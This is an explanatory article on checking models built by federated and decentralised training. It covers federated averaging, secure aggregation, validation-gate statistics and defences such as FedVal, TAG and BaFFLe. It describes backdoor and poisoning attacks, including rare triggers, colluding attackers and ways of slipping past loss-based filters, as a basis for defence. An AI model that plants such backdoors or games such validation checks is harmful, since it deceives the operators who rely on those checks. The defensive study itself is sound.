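# Validation Gates and Behavioural Monitoring for Models Produced by Distributed Training

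## What is distributed training, and why does the model it produces need checking?

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model with the computation or data spread over many machines. Companies routinely do this in their own data centres, where they control every machine. Checking the result is much harder when the machines belong to different parties, such as phone owners, hospitals, banks or volunteers with spare graphics processors. Each participant influences the finished model, and whoever releases it usually cannot see the data each one used.

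The best-known form of distributed training is federated learning, in which participants keep control of their own data and a server usually coordinates the work. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies among Google's uses of it, and mentions production systems at Apple and Meta. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals have used federated learning to train models on their separate medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors. The same paper describes a newer Google system that sends encrypted data to secure server hardware instead of training on the phone.

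Researchers call training across phones cross-device and training across institutions cross-silo. The organisers of cross-device training cannot vet millions of phone owners, whereas a dozen hospitals know one another and can sign contracts. Even so, trust can be an obstacle in cross-silo projects. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. The obstacles they recorded include establishing trust between the parties and a lack of clear standards for evaluating the model.

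### One round of federated averaging

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step so as to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, showed how to do this when the examples stay on the participants' devices. Their method, federated averaging, repeats one round many times:

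1. The server picks a random subset of the participants and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen participant trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each sends its result back to the server.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data.

In symbols, the last step is

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

where wᵏₜ₊₁ stands for the weights that participant k has reached by the end of its local training in round t, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across the participants in the round. The difference between a participant's weights and the ones the server sent out is its update, and the average is the aggregated model. Participants can send either the weights or the update, since the server can work out one from the other.

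In a simple example, three participants train a model with a single weight, currently 0.50. Ana has 200 examples, and her training moves the weight to 0.90. Ben has 300 examples and ends at 0.60. Chloe has 500 and ends at 0.52. The server computes 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.62. The weight has risen by 0.12, and Ana, with a fifth of the data, supplied 0.08 of that. She may have unusual but good examples, or she may be trying to steer the model. The result of 0.62 fits either explanation, and many other combinations of three updates would also produce it.

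Averaging the weights of separately trained models works only if the models start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, and the resulting model performed badly. When both models started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training data than either model alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending out one common model. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a baseline that communicated after every training step.

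### Training without a server, and training in a pipeline

Some systems do without the server. In decentralised learning, each machine (a node) keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it only with its neighbours in a network. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, give the standard round. Every node i trains its copy locally, sends the result to its neighbours, and then replaces its own copy with a weighted average:

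θᵢ (new) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the locally trained model of node j, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives it. Each row of W sums to 1, and Wᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i itself or one of its neighbours. Information therefore takes several rounds to reach the whole network. This makes the model harder to check, because no single party sees all the updates in a round and each node has to judge its neighbours using only the data it holds.

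Both arrangements work only if every participant can hold the whole model. Large language models often do not fit on one volunteer's machine, so decentralised projects also use pipelines. A pipeline divides the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and different parties run different stages. For each batch of text, the first stage computes intermediate values, called activations, and passes them to the second stage. This continues through the last stage, where the system calculates the loss. Gradients, which give the direction in which each value should change to lower the loss, then pass back through the stages in reverse order. Practical systems often run several copies of each stage and average across the copies of that stage.

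Checks designed for averaged updates do not carry over to the traffic between pipeline stages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each party's output feeds directly into another's computation, so a corrupted activation affects every later stage. The error can grow and cross an alarm threshold only several stages downstream, where the alarm flags an honest party. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a participant in the middle of the pipeline is handicapped because it sees neither the input text nor the output text. The participant still has complete control over its own layers.

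### Why honest updates look suspicious

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same source in the same proportions. If a server dealt one pile of examples out to participants at random, each participant would hold a fair sample of the whole. Real participants' data are not fair samples, because one person types in Welsh, another photographs only dogs, and a children's hospital sees different illnesses from a clinic for veterans. Such data are non-IID, which McMahan and colleagues treat as a defining feature of federated learning.

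Honest updates disagree when participants hold different kinds of data, which makes malicious updates harder to identify. Robust aggregation rules look for updates that stand apart from the rest, or replace the average with a measure less affected by extreme values, such as the median. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, explain that many of these rules rely on honest updates being close together. With strongly non-IID data, a rule may discard a useful update from an unusual participant or accept a malicious one that resembles an honest outlier. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a node whose images mostly belong to one class. Its updates naturally push the model towards that class, and a neighbour looking for an attack can mistake this for one.

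Experimenters usually produce this skew artificially by drawing each participant's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α, with smaller values of α giving more lopsided mixes. Dang and colleagues cite tests with severe skew (α = 0.1) in which the median and several other robust rules gave much lower accuracy than on IID data. In other experiments they cite, some backdoor attacks weakened as the data became more varied, but honest and malicious updates also became more alike. A detection rate measured on evenly mixed data is therefore weak evidence of performance on real participants.

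### Secure aggregation

A model update can reveal a user's data even if the data itself never leaves their phone. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model. Common designs have at least one weight for each word in the vocabulary, and that weight's gradient is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads a single user's update can list the words they typed. The server needs only the sum of the users' updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only that sum to the server.

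The core of the protocol is simple enough to do by hand. In hundredths, the three contributions from the earlier example are 8 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 1 for Chloe. All arithmetic wraps round at 100, like a clock with a hundred hours. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their contribution and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 57, Ana and Chloe on 20, and Ben and Chloe on 71.

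- Ana sends 8 + 57 + 20 = 85.
- Ben sends 3 − 57 + 71 = 17.
- Chloe sends 1 − 20 − 71 = −90, which wraps round to 10.

The server adds 85, 17 and 10 to get 112, which wraps round to 12. This is the correct total because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about Ana's 8 from the 85 alone. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out halfway. Later designs mainly improve efficiency. In *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a small committee of participants does the adding, and the server still learns only the total.

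The same property also protects an attacker. If Ana had sent a poisoned contribution, her masked number would have looked just as random, and nobody could have compared her contribution with Ben's. Some newer protocols let participants prove a limited fact about a hidden update, such as that its size is below a limit. Without such an addition, the aggregated model is the first thing the server can inspect.

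### Poisoning, and the 2018 result

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model by someone who takes part in its training. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training examples or their labels. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update, which need not correspond to any real data.

The attacker's aim matters more for testing. Untargeted poisoning is sabotage that lowers the model's overall performance, so it tends to be visible. Ersoy and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on pipelines in which a malicious node flipped the signs of the activations it passed on. Anyone watching the loss could tell that something was wrong, though not necessarily who was responsible. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so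 it should pass an ordinary accuracy test. Some backdoors have even been proven, under cryptographic assumptions, to escape every efficient test.

The problem in its present form goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). Earlier poisoning research had mostly given the attacker a share of the training data. A federated participant controls its whole training process and the weights it submits, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that this is enough to replace the joint model with one of the attacker's making. In an image experiment with 100 participants, ten of them chosen per round, a single attacker chosen in a single round made the joint model label cars with a particular feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. Accuracy on this hidden task rose immediately to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. In a word-prediction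 experiment with about 80,000 participants, compromising eight participants was as effective as having 400 poison only their data.

These were simulations with small networks, of 2.7 million and 10 million weights, and in the image tests only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature. The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training, quickly if the attack came early and slowly if the model had nearly converged. Limiting each participant's influence and adding noise helped somewhat but reduced accuracy. An accuracy test is still not enough, because the backdoor only needs to be present on the day the model is released. Removing the server doesn't help much by itself either. Biswas and colleagues put one attacker among 16 nodes, and the backdoor worked on over 60% of triggered inputs on average across the honest nodes, and on over 80% at the attacker's direct neighbours.

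### How to count a check's mistakes

That last percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. Some papers call it backdoor accuracy. Researchers can measure it because they planted the backdoor themselves. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) notes that a defender cannot measure it, because only the attacker knows which inputs to try.

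Two other rates measure the check itself. The false positive rate is the share of clean models or updates that the check rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of poisoned ones that it accepts. Making a check stricter generally lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. Andreina and colleagues report that their method caught up to 100% of the attacks they tried, with a false positive rate below 5%. Whether 5% is low depends on how rare attacks are. If one round in 1,000 is poisoned, a check with a 5% false positive rate and no misses would raise about 50 false alarms and one true one over those 1,000 rounds. Dolatabadi and colleagues aim for a false positive rate under 1% in their pipeline monitor, and they still ban a participant for mild anomalies only after five of them. A long enough stretch without anomalies reduces the count.

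### Where a check can sit

Checks on individual updates come earliest and are the only ones that can exclude a particular participant before any harm is done. They require access to each update, which plain secure aggregation prevents. In a pipeline, the equivalent is to check the activations and gradients that each party passes on. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, sort most checks on updates into two families. Distance-based checks measure how far an update lies from a reference, such as the average of the other updates. Behaviour-based checks apply the update and measure the model's performance on test examples.

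They argue that both checks have a built-in limit. A distance check loose enough to let participants learn from one another also lets through manipulation of about the same size. A behaviour check is only as good as the checker's own data, and the participants with the most to gain from other people's data have the least adequate data of their own. The second argument is weaker for a server with a large, representative held-out set (labelled examples kept out of training), though such a server also has less need of the participants.

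A check on each round's aggregated model works even under secure aggregation, because the server has access to that model anyway. In one such check, by Andreina and colleagues, the new model's errors in each class are compared with those of recently accepted models, and participants vote on the result. If the model fails, the server discards the round and keeps the previous weights. This discards honest updates along with malicious ones and does not identify who sent the malicious ones.

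The release candidate is the aggregated model put forward for deployment. Testers check it once per release, so they have time for slower and more varied tests and can compare it with a reference model they already trust. The candidate also contains all the changes accumulated since the last release, including those too small to detect in any single round's check. Without a server, the nodes hold different models, so somebody must first choose one or combine them. In a pipeline, somebody must first assemble the stages. If the candidate fails, the remaining options are to keep the old model in service, return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain.

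## How does a held-out validation gate decide, and how small a change can it see?

A validation gate usually compares a release candidate with a reference model on the same held-out set and rejects the candidate if it does clearly worse. The hard part is deciding how much worse counts as "clearly". Two equally good models with different training histories will still disagree on some examples, so a gate that rejected every lower score would reject nearly half of all harmless candidates.

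GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, advises institutions that train a model together to define release thresholds and failure criteria in the project's configuration. Failure criteria are the conditions under which the institutions will stop training, repeat it or call for a review. Setting these numbers early helps because a team that has already seen the score can usually find a threshold that lets its model through.

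### Counting the changed verdicts

Most held-out examples carry no information about which model is better, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. The useful examples are the ones where the verdict changes. Let b be the number that the reference model gets right and the candidate gets wrong, and c the number that go the other way. With n examples in the set, accuracy has dropped by (b − c) / n. Here is a made-up result for 10,000 examples:

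| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 9,035 | 165 |
| Reference wrong | 135 | 665 |

The reference model scores 92.0% and the candidate 91.7%. If the two were equally good, each of the 300 changed verdicts would be like a coin toss. The standard error of the accuracy difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, would then be √(b + c) / n. This gives a simple acceptance rule: reject the candidate if

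(b − c) / √(b + c) > 1.645

and accept it otherwise. The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and sets the false positive rate at about 5%. Statisticians call this a one-sided McNemar test.

The square root of 300 is about 17.3, so the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, and the gate rejects any candidate with a net loss of more than about 28 examples. The candidate in the table has a net loss of 30, so it just fails. It would have passed with 164 changes for the worse and 136 for the better, a net loss of 28.

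The gate would reject a candidate whose real drop is exactly at the alarm line, about 0.29 points, only half the time, because chance pushes the measured drop below the line as often as above it. For the gate to reject 80% of damaged candidates, their real drop must be about 0.43 points (1.645 standard errors to reach the line, plus another 0.84 to allow for chance variation).

Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many examples. If 3% of verdicts change, as in the table, a set of 1,000 examples can detect a drop of about 1.4 points with the same reliability, and a set of 100,000 can detect about 0.14 points. Testing both models on the same examples also makes a much smaller drop detectable. If the tester had measured the two models on separate sets of 10,000, the standard error at 92% accuracy would be 0.38 points, and the detectable drop would be nearly a full point.

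These figures assume that the examples are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 10,000 examples are messages from 200 people, 50 from each, and that changes of verdict on messages from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The set is then equivalent to about 1,700 independent examples, and the detectable drop rises from 0.43 points to about 1. A tester can avoid the problem by collecting messages from more people, with fewer from each.

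Right-or-wrong scoring also ignores how confident the model is in each answer. For a model that predicts the next word, the tester can subtract the reference model's loss from the candidate's on every example and test whether the average difference is above zero. This can detect small drops in confidence that have not yet changed an answer.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a candidate is undamaged, especially when the held-out set is small, because a small set seldom gives a significant result. A stricter rule requires evidence that the candidate is good enough. The team chooses the largest drop it would tolerate, say 0.5 points, and accepts the candidate only if the measured drop plus 1.645 standard errors is below that. In the example above, the measured drop would have to be under about 0.21 points, and a candidate exactly as good as the reference would pass about 89% of the time.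 With a small held-out set, hardly any candidate would pass, so the team would have to collect more data.

### Flaws that are too rare to count

An attacker can introduce a flaw that lowers overall accuracy by much less than 0.43 points. Suppose the flaw makes the model fail on one kind of natural input that appears once in 10,000 examples on average. The chance that a random held-out set of 10,000 contains no such input is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. When the set does contain one, the flaw typically adds a single error, which is too few to detect among 300 changed verdicts.

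A set of about 30,000 examples would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of these inputs, which is enough for someone who already knows which example to look at. But the gate measures only a drop of 0.01 points, and it would need about 19 million examples to detect that with 80% power against the same background of changed verdicts. Even if nothing else changed between the two models, the test could not reject a candidate at the 5% level until the candidate had made five new errors and no corrections, because four fair coin tosses all come up heads more than 5% of the time.

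No sample size helps if the trigger never occurs naturally. An attacker can choose a string of characters that no user would type by accident, so even a million ordinary messages would not contain it. The racing stripes that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used are an easier case, because striped cars do exist. A tester who thought to collect a few dozen photographs of them could find the fault at once.

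### Testing each class and group separately

Some damage is easy to see when the tester checks groups of examples separately. Suppose the tester divides the 10,000 examples into 20 groups of 500, and accuracy falls by 5 points in one group and nowhere else. The model makes 25 extra errors, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.25 points, so the candidate will probably pass the overall test. Within the affected group, however, about 40 verdicts will change, about 32 of them for the worse, and a split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance.

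Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A single test at the 5% level passes a harmless candidate 95% of the time. Twenty independent tests all pass it with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the gate raises at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty runs at 0.25%. Each test then needs stronger evidence to reject a candidate. If 15 verdicts in a group have changed, the uncorrected test rejects the candidate when at least 12 are for the worse, while the corrected test requires at least 14.

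It is therefore worth choosing the groups carefully. GovTech Singapore recommends metrics for each participant, and for subgroups of people where the law and the data permit. A network of 12 hospitals would need 12 tests, and testing by age or sex would add more. A team can reserve most of its 5% for the groups where an error would do most harm and treat results for the other groups as prompts for a closer look.

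### Stale, leaked and worn-out test sets

A held-out set becomes outdated when real-world data changes. If a keyboard model is tested on last year's messages, learning this year's words will not raise its score, and may lower it if the model has become worse at predicting older usage. The test would also miss any damage confined to the new words. GovTech Singapore lists differences in collection period among the things participants should check, and suggests either aligning the periods or measuring whether older data makes performance worse.

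Leakage means information about the test examples has reached the training process. This is hard to rule out in distributed training, because the tester cannot search the participants' data for copies of the held-out examples, and a popular public benchmark may well be on some of their disks. Leaked examples make the gate less sensitive. If the model has memorised the answers to 30% of the held-out set, a fault that lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on fresh inputs will lower it by only 0.35 points on that set.

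Subtler leaks have affected research on the defences. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, re-examined methods that use a small set of trusted data on the server to judge participants, applied to network intrusion detection. They found that earlier experiments, including a previous version of their own, had scaled the input features using statistics from the whole dataset, including the test examples. The server's trusted data had also come from the same pool as the participants' data, so the two were more alike than they would be in a real deployment. They removed both faults and repeated every configuration with six random seeds. An initial run with three seeds had suggested a large, significant advantage for their own method on one dataset, but this did not hold when they added the other three seeds.

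Finally, a held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good candidates on the set of 10,000 and releases the one with the highest score. Chance alone will make that candidate look about 0.3 points better than it is. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad candidate will pass. A candidate with a real drop of 0.43 points passes one time in five. If a team keeps retraining on the same poisoned data and resubmitting, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is about 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. Published comparisons of defences can have a similar problem. *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a defence against sabotage, reports each method's highest accuracy at any point in training, which a real operator could reach only by stopping at the right moment.

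The remedy is to keep two sets. Developers can use the first as often as they like and keep the second unused until the final decision. Having the gate return only a pass or a fail also helps, because exact scores let developers and attackers adjust their models to the set. Even so, comparing each candidate only with the last accepted model can let through ten successive drops of 0.2 points, which is one reason to use alarms that track performance over many rounds.

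### Rejecting updates by their effect on the loss

A server with held-out data can also use it to filter participants' updates before averaging them, if it can access each update separately.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to reject participants' contributions using a small validation set. For each participant, the server computes the aggregated model with and without that participant's contribution and tests both models on the validation set. In error-rate-based rejection, the participant's score is the error rate with the contribution minus the error rate without it. Loss-based rejection uses the loss instead. The server then drops the c participants with the highest scores and averages the rest. It has to know c, an upper bound on the number of attackers, in advance.

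Fang and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 examples. The server combined updates with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. Their attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Rejection by error rate only reduced it to 21%, while rejection by loss brought it back to 12%. The small validation set probably explains the difference. With 100 examples, the error rate changes in steps of one percentage point, and one participant in a hundred seldom changes it that much, but the loss responds to much smaller changes in the model.

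Loss-based rejection did far less for Krum, a rule that adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. The error rate was 14% without the attack, 72% with it, and still 58% after rejection. In this attack the malicious updates are near-copies of one another. If the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another, so the models with and without that update are almost the same and the update does not look harmful. A check that removes one participant at a time is therefore poorly suited to attackers who work together.

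Having to know c is also a problem, because attackers get through if it is too low and the server discards honest work in every round if it is too high. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) avoid the need to know c in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. Their server measures each submitted model's loss on its own trusted data, splits the losses into low and high groups with a standard clustering method, and averages only the models in the low group. In tests with 10 participants on three image datasets, this was more accurate than the plain average, the median, Krum and two related rules. The attacks were crude, consisting of swapped labels, reversed updates and added noise.

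The split can discard an honest participant or miss an attacker. Suppose four honest participants have losses of 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.90, the last because its data are unusual. The clustering starts from the lowest and highest values, so it puts 0.90 in a group of its own and the server discards it, although nobody has attacked. If an attacker with a loss of 2.40 joins, the attacker is alone in the high group and the participant at 0.90 moves into the low group, which the server keeps. An attacker at 0.90 could therefore avoid being discarded if an accomplice had a loss of 2.40. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that attackers act independently and that honest participants have similar data, which excludes both problems from their analysis.

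Other recent tests are less favourable to this family of methods. *FedGraM* compares existing defences, including the older technique from which error-rate-based rejection derives, and reports that their accuracy fell as the share of malicious participants grew. *TriGuard-FL* (2026), which proposes a rival approach, argues that rejection discards updates that could be corrected, and that this can slow learning when participants' data differ. This is a judgement from the literature, not a measurement. The difficulties are greater for large language models. *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (2024) points out that participants may be training on quite different tasks, so an honest update can easily score badly on the server's examples. It is also unclear which examples would measure such a model properly, and scoring every update separately takes a lot of computation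 at that size.

### FedVal

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, replaced the choice between keeping and rejecting an update with a sliding scale. Their server gives every participant a score on a small labelled validation set, and the participant's weight in the average is its share of the total score. For participant d, the score is

S(d) = Σₖ [ max(1, (L̄ₖ / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄ₖ − Lₖ,d) / MADₖ + C · s₁ ]

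The sum runs over the classes k. Lₖ,d is the loss of participant d's model on the validation examples of class k, L̄ₖ is the average of that loss over all participants in the round, and L̄ is the average loss over the whole validation set. MADₖ, a mean absolute deviation, measures how widely the losses are spread. Valadi and colleagues set both s₁ and C to 3 and added a similar term for the overall loss.

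Suppose a class has an average loss of 0.50, no worse than the other classes, and a spread of 0.10. An average participant scores the baseline C · s₁, which is 9. A participant with a loss of 0.40 is one spread better than average and scores 12, which is 3 more. One with a loss of 0.80 is three spreads worse than average and scores 0. A poor result on one class doesn't exclude a participant that does well on the others.

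The factor with the exponent s₂ gives more weight to classes that the model handles badly. If the average loss on a class is twice the overall average and s₂ is 3, its starting value, the factor is 2³ = 8. A participant one spread better than average on that class then gets 9 + 24 = 33, compared with 12 on an ordinary class. This shifts the average towards participants with good data on that class.

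In every round, the FedVal server tries five values of s₂ and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the validation set. One experiment ran for 200 rounds, so the server could use the same few examples up to 1,000 times. A team that uses FedVal therefore needs separate data for its release gate.

Valadi and colleagues reported that FedVal still produced a working model when 80% of participants were malicious. Loss-based rejection, which they set to remove 40% of participants in each round, failed to converge when 40% were malicious. FedVal judges participants using the server's data, so the number of attackers matters less than in a majority vote, which cannot work when most participants are malicious. The 80% figure applies to an untargeted attack designed to wreck the model, which has a large effect on the loss.

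A small validation set is also enough to catch these attacks, because the damage they do is large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one validation example per class was enough against the untargeted attack. A targeted attack that relabelled horses as deer required 75 examples in total, and Valadi and colleagues concluded that 10 per class gives considerable protection. A set of 100 examples could not replace a release gate, however, because the smallest drop that the paired test can flag with it is 5 points.

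In the horse attack that Valadi and colleagues call a backdoor, the attackers changed the labels on ordinary pictures of horses and used no hidden trigger. The validation set also contains ordinary pictures of horses. FedVal and loss-based rejection both gave almost full protection against the attack with up to 20% of participants malicious. This is good evidence about misclassified horses, but we can infer little from it about a backdoor that needs a special mark in the corner of the picture.

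FedVal's most distinctive result is its effect on under-represented groups. In a collection of handwriting from 3,597 people, lowercase letters were much rarer than digits. Plain federated averaging recognised 32% of the lowercase letters and FedVal recognised 53%, with similar accuracy on the common characters. On American census data, where the model predicts income, Valadi and colleagues extended the score to cover recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. Recall for under-represented groups rose from 19% to 50%. In a third experiment, 70% of participants had no examples of two of the ten image classes. FedVal learned those two classes, but most methods scored close to zero on them because the majority's updates outweighed those from the few participants who had examples of them.

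Part of this result comes from the validation set, which Valadi and colleagues balanced across classes. In the handwriting comparison, they gave loss-based rejection a validation set with the same uneven mix as the training data, then tested every method on balanced data. Whoever assembles the validation set also decides which groups benefit. The score doesn't help a group that is missing from the set, and updates from that group's members may simply look bad.

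Colluding attackers can also exploit the average loss. One sends a terrible model that raises the average, so that the others' smaller attacks look good by comparison. Valadi and colleagues considered this mostly irrelevant to classification because the losses there are limited. But the cross-entropy loss they used for the census data has no upper limit, so an implementer would be wise to impose one.

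*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) later compared FedVal with its own method, which checks data on the participants' side. Under attacks that add carefully chosen noise to training images, this method lost less accuracy than FedVal. It was also faster, taking about 530 seconds, compared with 670 for FedVal and 485 for training with no check. However, Kumar and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, and they did not include backdoors with triggers.

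### TAG

Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, did aim at backdoors with triggers. Their method depends on a side effect: training a model to respond to a trigger also tends to change its outputs on clean inputs, especially its scores for the class the attacker wants. The server looks for such changes with a small set of clean data:

1. It trains its own copy of the current model on the clean data, as an honest participant would.
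2. It runs the current model, its own copy and every participant's model on the same data, and records the raw score each gives to each class.
3. For each class, it measures how far each newly trained model's scores have moved from the current model's.
4. It takes the largest movement in its own copy, multiplies it by a constant, and excludes any participant whose largest movement reaches that limit.

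Step 3 uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. If the server's own copy has moved by at most 0.15 and the constant is 2, the limit is 0.30. A participant whose scores moved by 0.08 and 0.12 on two classes and 0.41 on a third is excluded, because 0.41 exceeds the limit. The limit can vary erratically from round to round, so the server also smooths it over time.

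Lavond and colleagues included the same attackers in every round from the start. With up to 40% of the updates malicious, TAG prevented two well-known backdoor attacks on three image datasets and reduced accuracy only slightly. Three other defences failed: the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, an earlier method that compares the direction of each update with that of an update computed on trusted data.

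The choice of constant matters, but an operator who has never seen the attack has no obvious way to make it. The constant was 2 for two of the datasets and 1.1 for the third. If the server's own copy moves by more than 0.5 in a round, a constant of 2 puts the unsmoothed limit above 1, and nobody can exceed it. Lavond and colleagues also acknowledge that quite different models can produce similar outputs. An attacker who deliberately trains for that result would be harder to detect than the ones they tested.

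Tusar and Sazid did not test TAG or FedVal, but their own method, RepGuard, also trains a model on trusted server data and compares the participants' models with it. Their trigger makes malicious traffic pass as harmless by adding a fixed amount to certain measurements of network traffic. With a small trigger of 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence and 10% with RepGuard. Once the trigger reached 2, the attack succeeded almost every time with or without a defence. Protection also varied by dataset. On one of the three datasets, methods with trusted data cut the success of a strong trigger from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%, but on the other two they gave no protection against it.

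In a separate experiment with a medium-sized trigger, Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger to test on its own examples. The attack success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They conclude that earlier reports of near-zero attack success rates for this family of defences had relied on knowing the trigger, which a real server does not.

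## Who can validate the model when the data are private?

FedVal, TAG and an ordinary release test all need labelled examples that resemble the participants' data. The server often has none, because the participants joined on condition that their data stayed with them. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing a model is trivial when one server manages all the data and difficult when participants do not expose theirs.

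A server can collect substitute examples, but *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) argues that these may not represent the participants' varied data. For instance, a network of clinics might test its model on a public collection of scans from two large hospitals. The model could do well on those scans but badly on scans from a clinic with an older machine, and the test would not reveal the problem.

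The participants have suitable examples, so they can test the aggregated model on their own machines, even under secure aggregation, and report a score or a verdict. But participants can lie about their results, and honest ones can be wrong.

### How reliable are honest reports?

*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) measured how far honest reports can mislead a server. The server used participants' test results to choose between 16 sets of training options, just as a server looking for attacks would rely on such results. A real server can reach only some participants at a time, since a phone may have to be idle, charging and on Wi-Fi before it takes part. With results from very few participants, the server picked worse options, and the final error rate rose by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on three other datasets. Using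 results from about 100 participants was nearly as good as using everyone's.

Small samples did more harm when participants' data differed. On two of the four datasets, many options that performed poorly overall did extremely well for a few participants, so a favourable report from one participant is weak evidence that an option performs well overall.

Even an accuracy score reveals something about the data behind it, so some servers add further random noise to the average score to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the published result barely depends on whether any one person took part. If 100 participants each report an accuracy, one of them can shift the average by at most 1 point. With a standard form of noise (Laplace noise, at a privacy setting of ε = 1), the published average is typically off by about 1.4 points, which would hide the 0.43-point drop that a central test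 on 10,000 examples could detect. With 1,000 participants, the noise shrinks to 0.14 points.

### BaFFLe

Andreina and colleagues turned participants' tests into a gate on every round. Their method, BaFFLe, works as follows:

1. The server picks n participants at random as voters. It sends them the new aggregated model and a history of the most recently accepted models.
2. Each voter runs all these models on its own labelled examples and counts the errors in each class.
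3. The voter works out how the error rates changed from each model to the next.
4. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, the voter votes to reject the new model.
5. If at least q voters reject it, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous weights. The number q is the quorum.

Voters look at changes, so a voter with unusual data does not raise an alarm merely because the model has always done badly on those data.

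Step 2 produces two error rates for each class: the share of the voter's examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get that class's label. Suppose a voter has 200 pictures. If the old model mislabelled 4 cars and the new one mislabels 10, the first rate for cars rises from 2% to 5%. If the old model wrongly labelled 2 pictures as birds and the new one wrongly labels 7, the second rate for birds rises from 1% to 3.5%. With ten classes there are 20 such changes, which together define a point in a 20-dimensional space. The points from harmless rounds should lie close together, and the point from a poisoned round should lie outside that group.

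To decide what counts as "apart", the voter computes a local outlier factor:

LOF(x) = (average density at the k points nearest to x) / (density at x)

The density at a point is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. The full definition also sets a minimum for very short distances. If the new point is on average 3 units from its nearest neighbours, and they are on average 1.5 units from theirs, the factor is 2. A factor near 1 means that the point is no more isolated than its neighbours. The test therefore adapts to the stage of training, because a modest jump stands out when recent changes have been small.

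The voter rejects the model if its factor is above the average for the last few accepted updates. With a history of 20 rounds, k is 10 and the average covers five updates. Suppose their factors were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.1. The voter would reject a new model with a factor of 1.2, even though the server recently accepted one with 1.3. Individual voters will therefore raise false alarms fairly easily, and the method depends on the quorum to filter them out.

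### Setting the quorum

Malicious voters can reject a clean model to stall the training, or accept a poisoned one to protect an accomplice. Let n_M be the number of malicious voters. If every honest voter judges correctly, the quorum has to satisfy

n_M < q ≤ n − n_M

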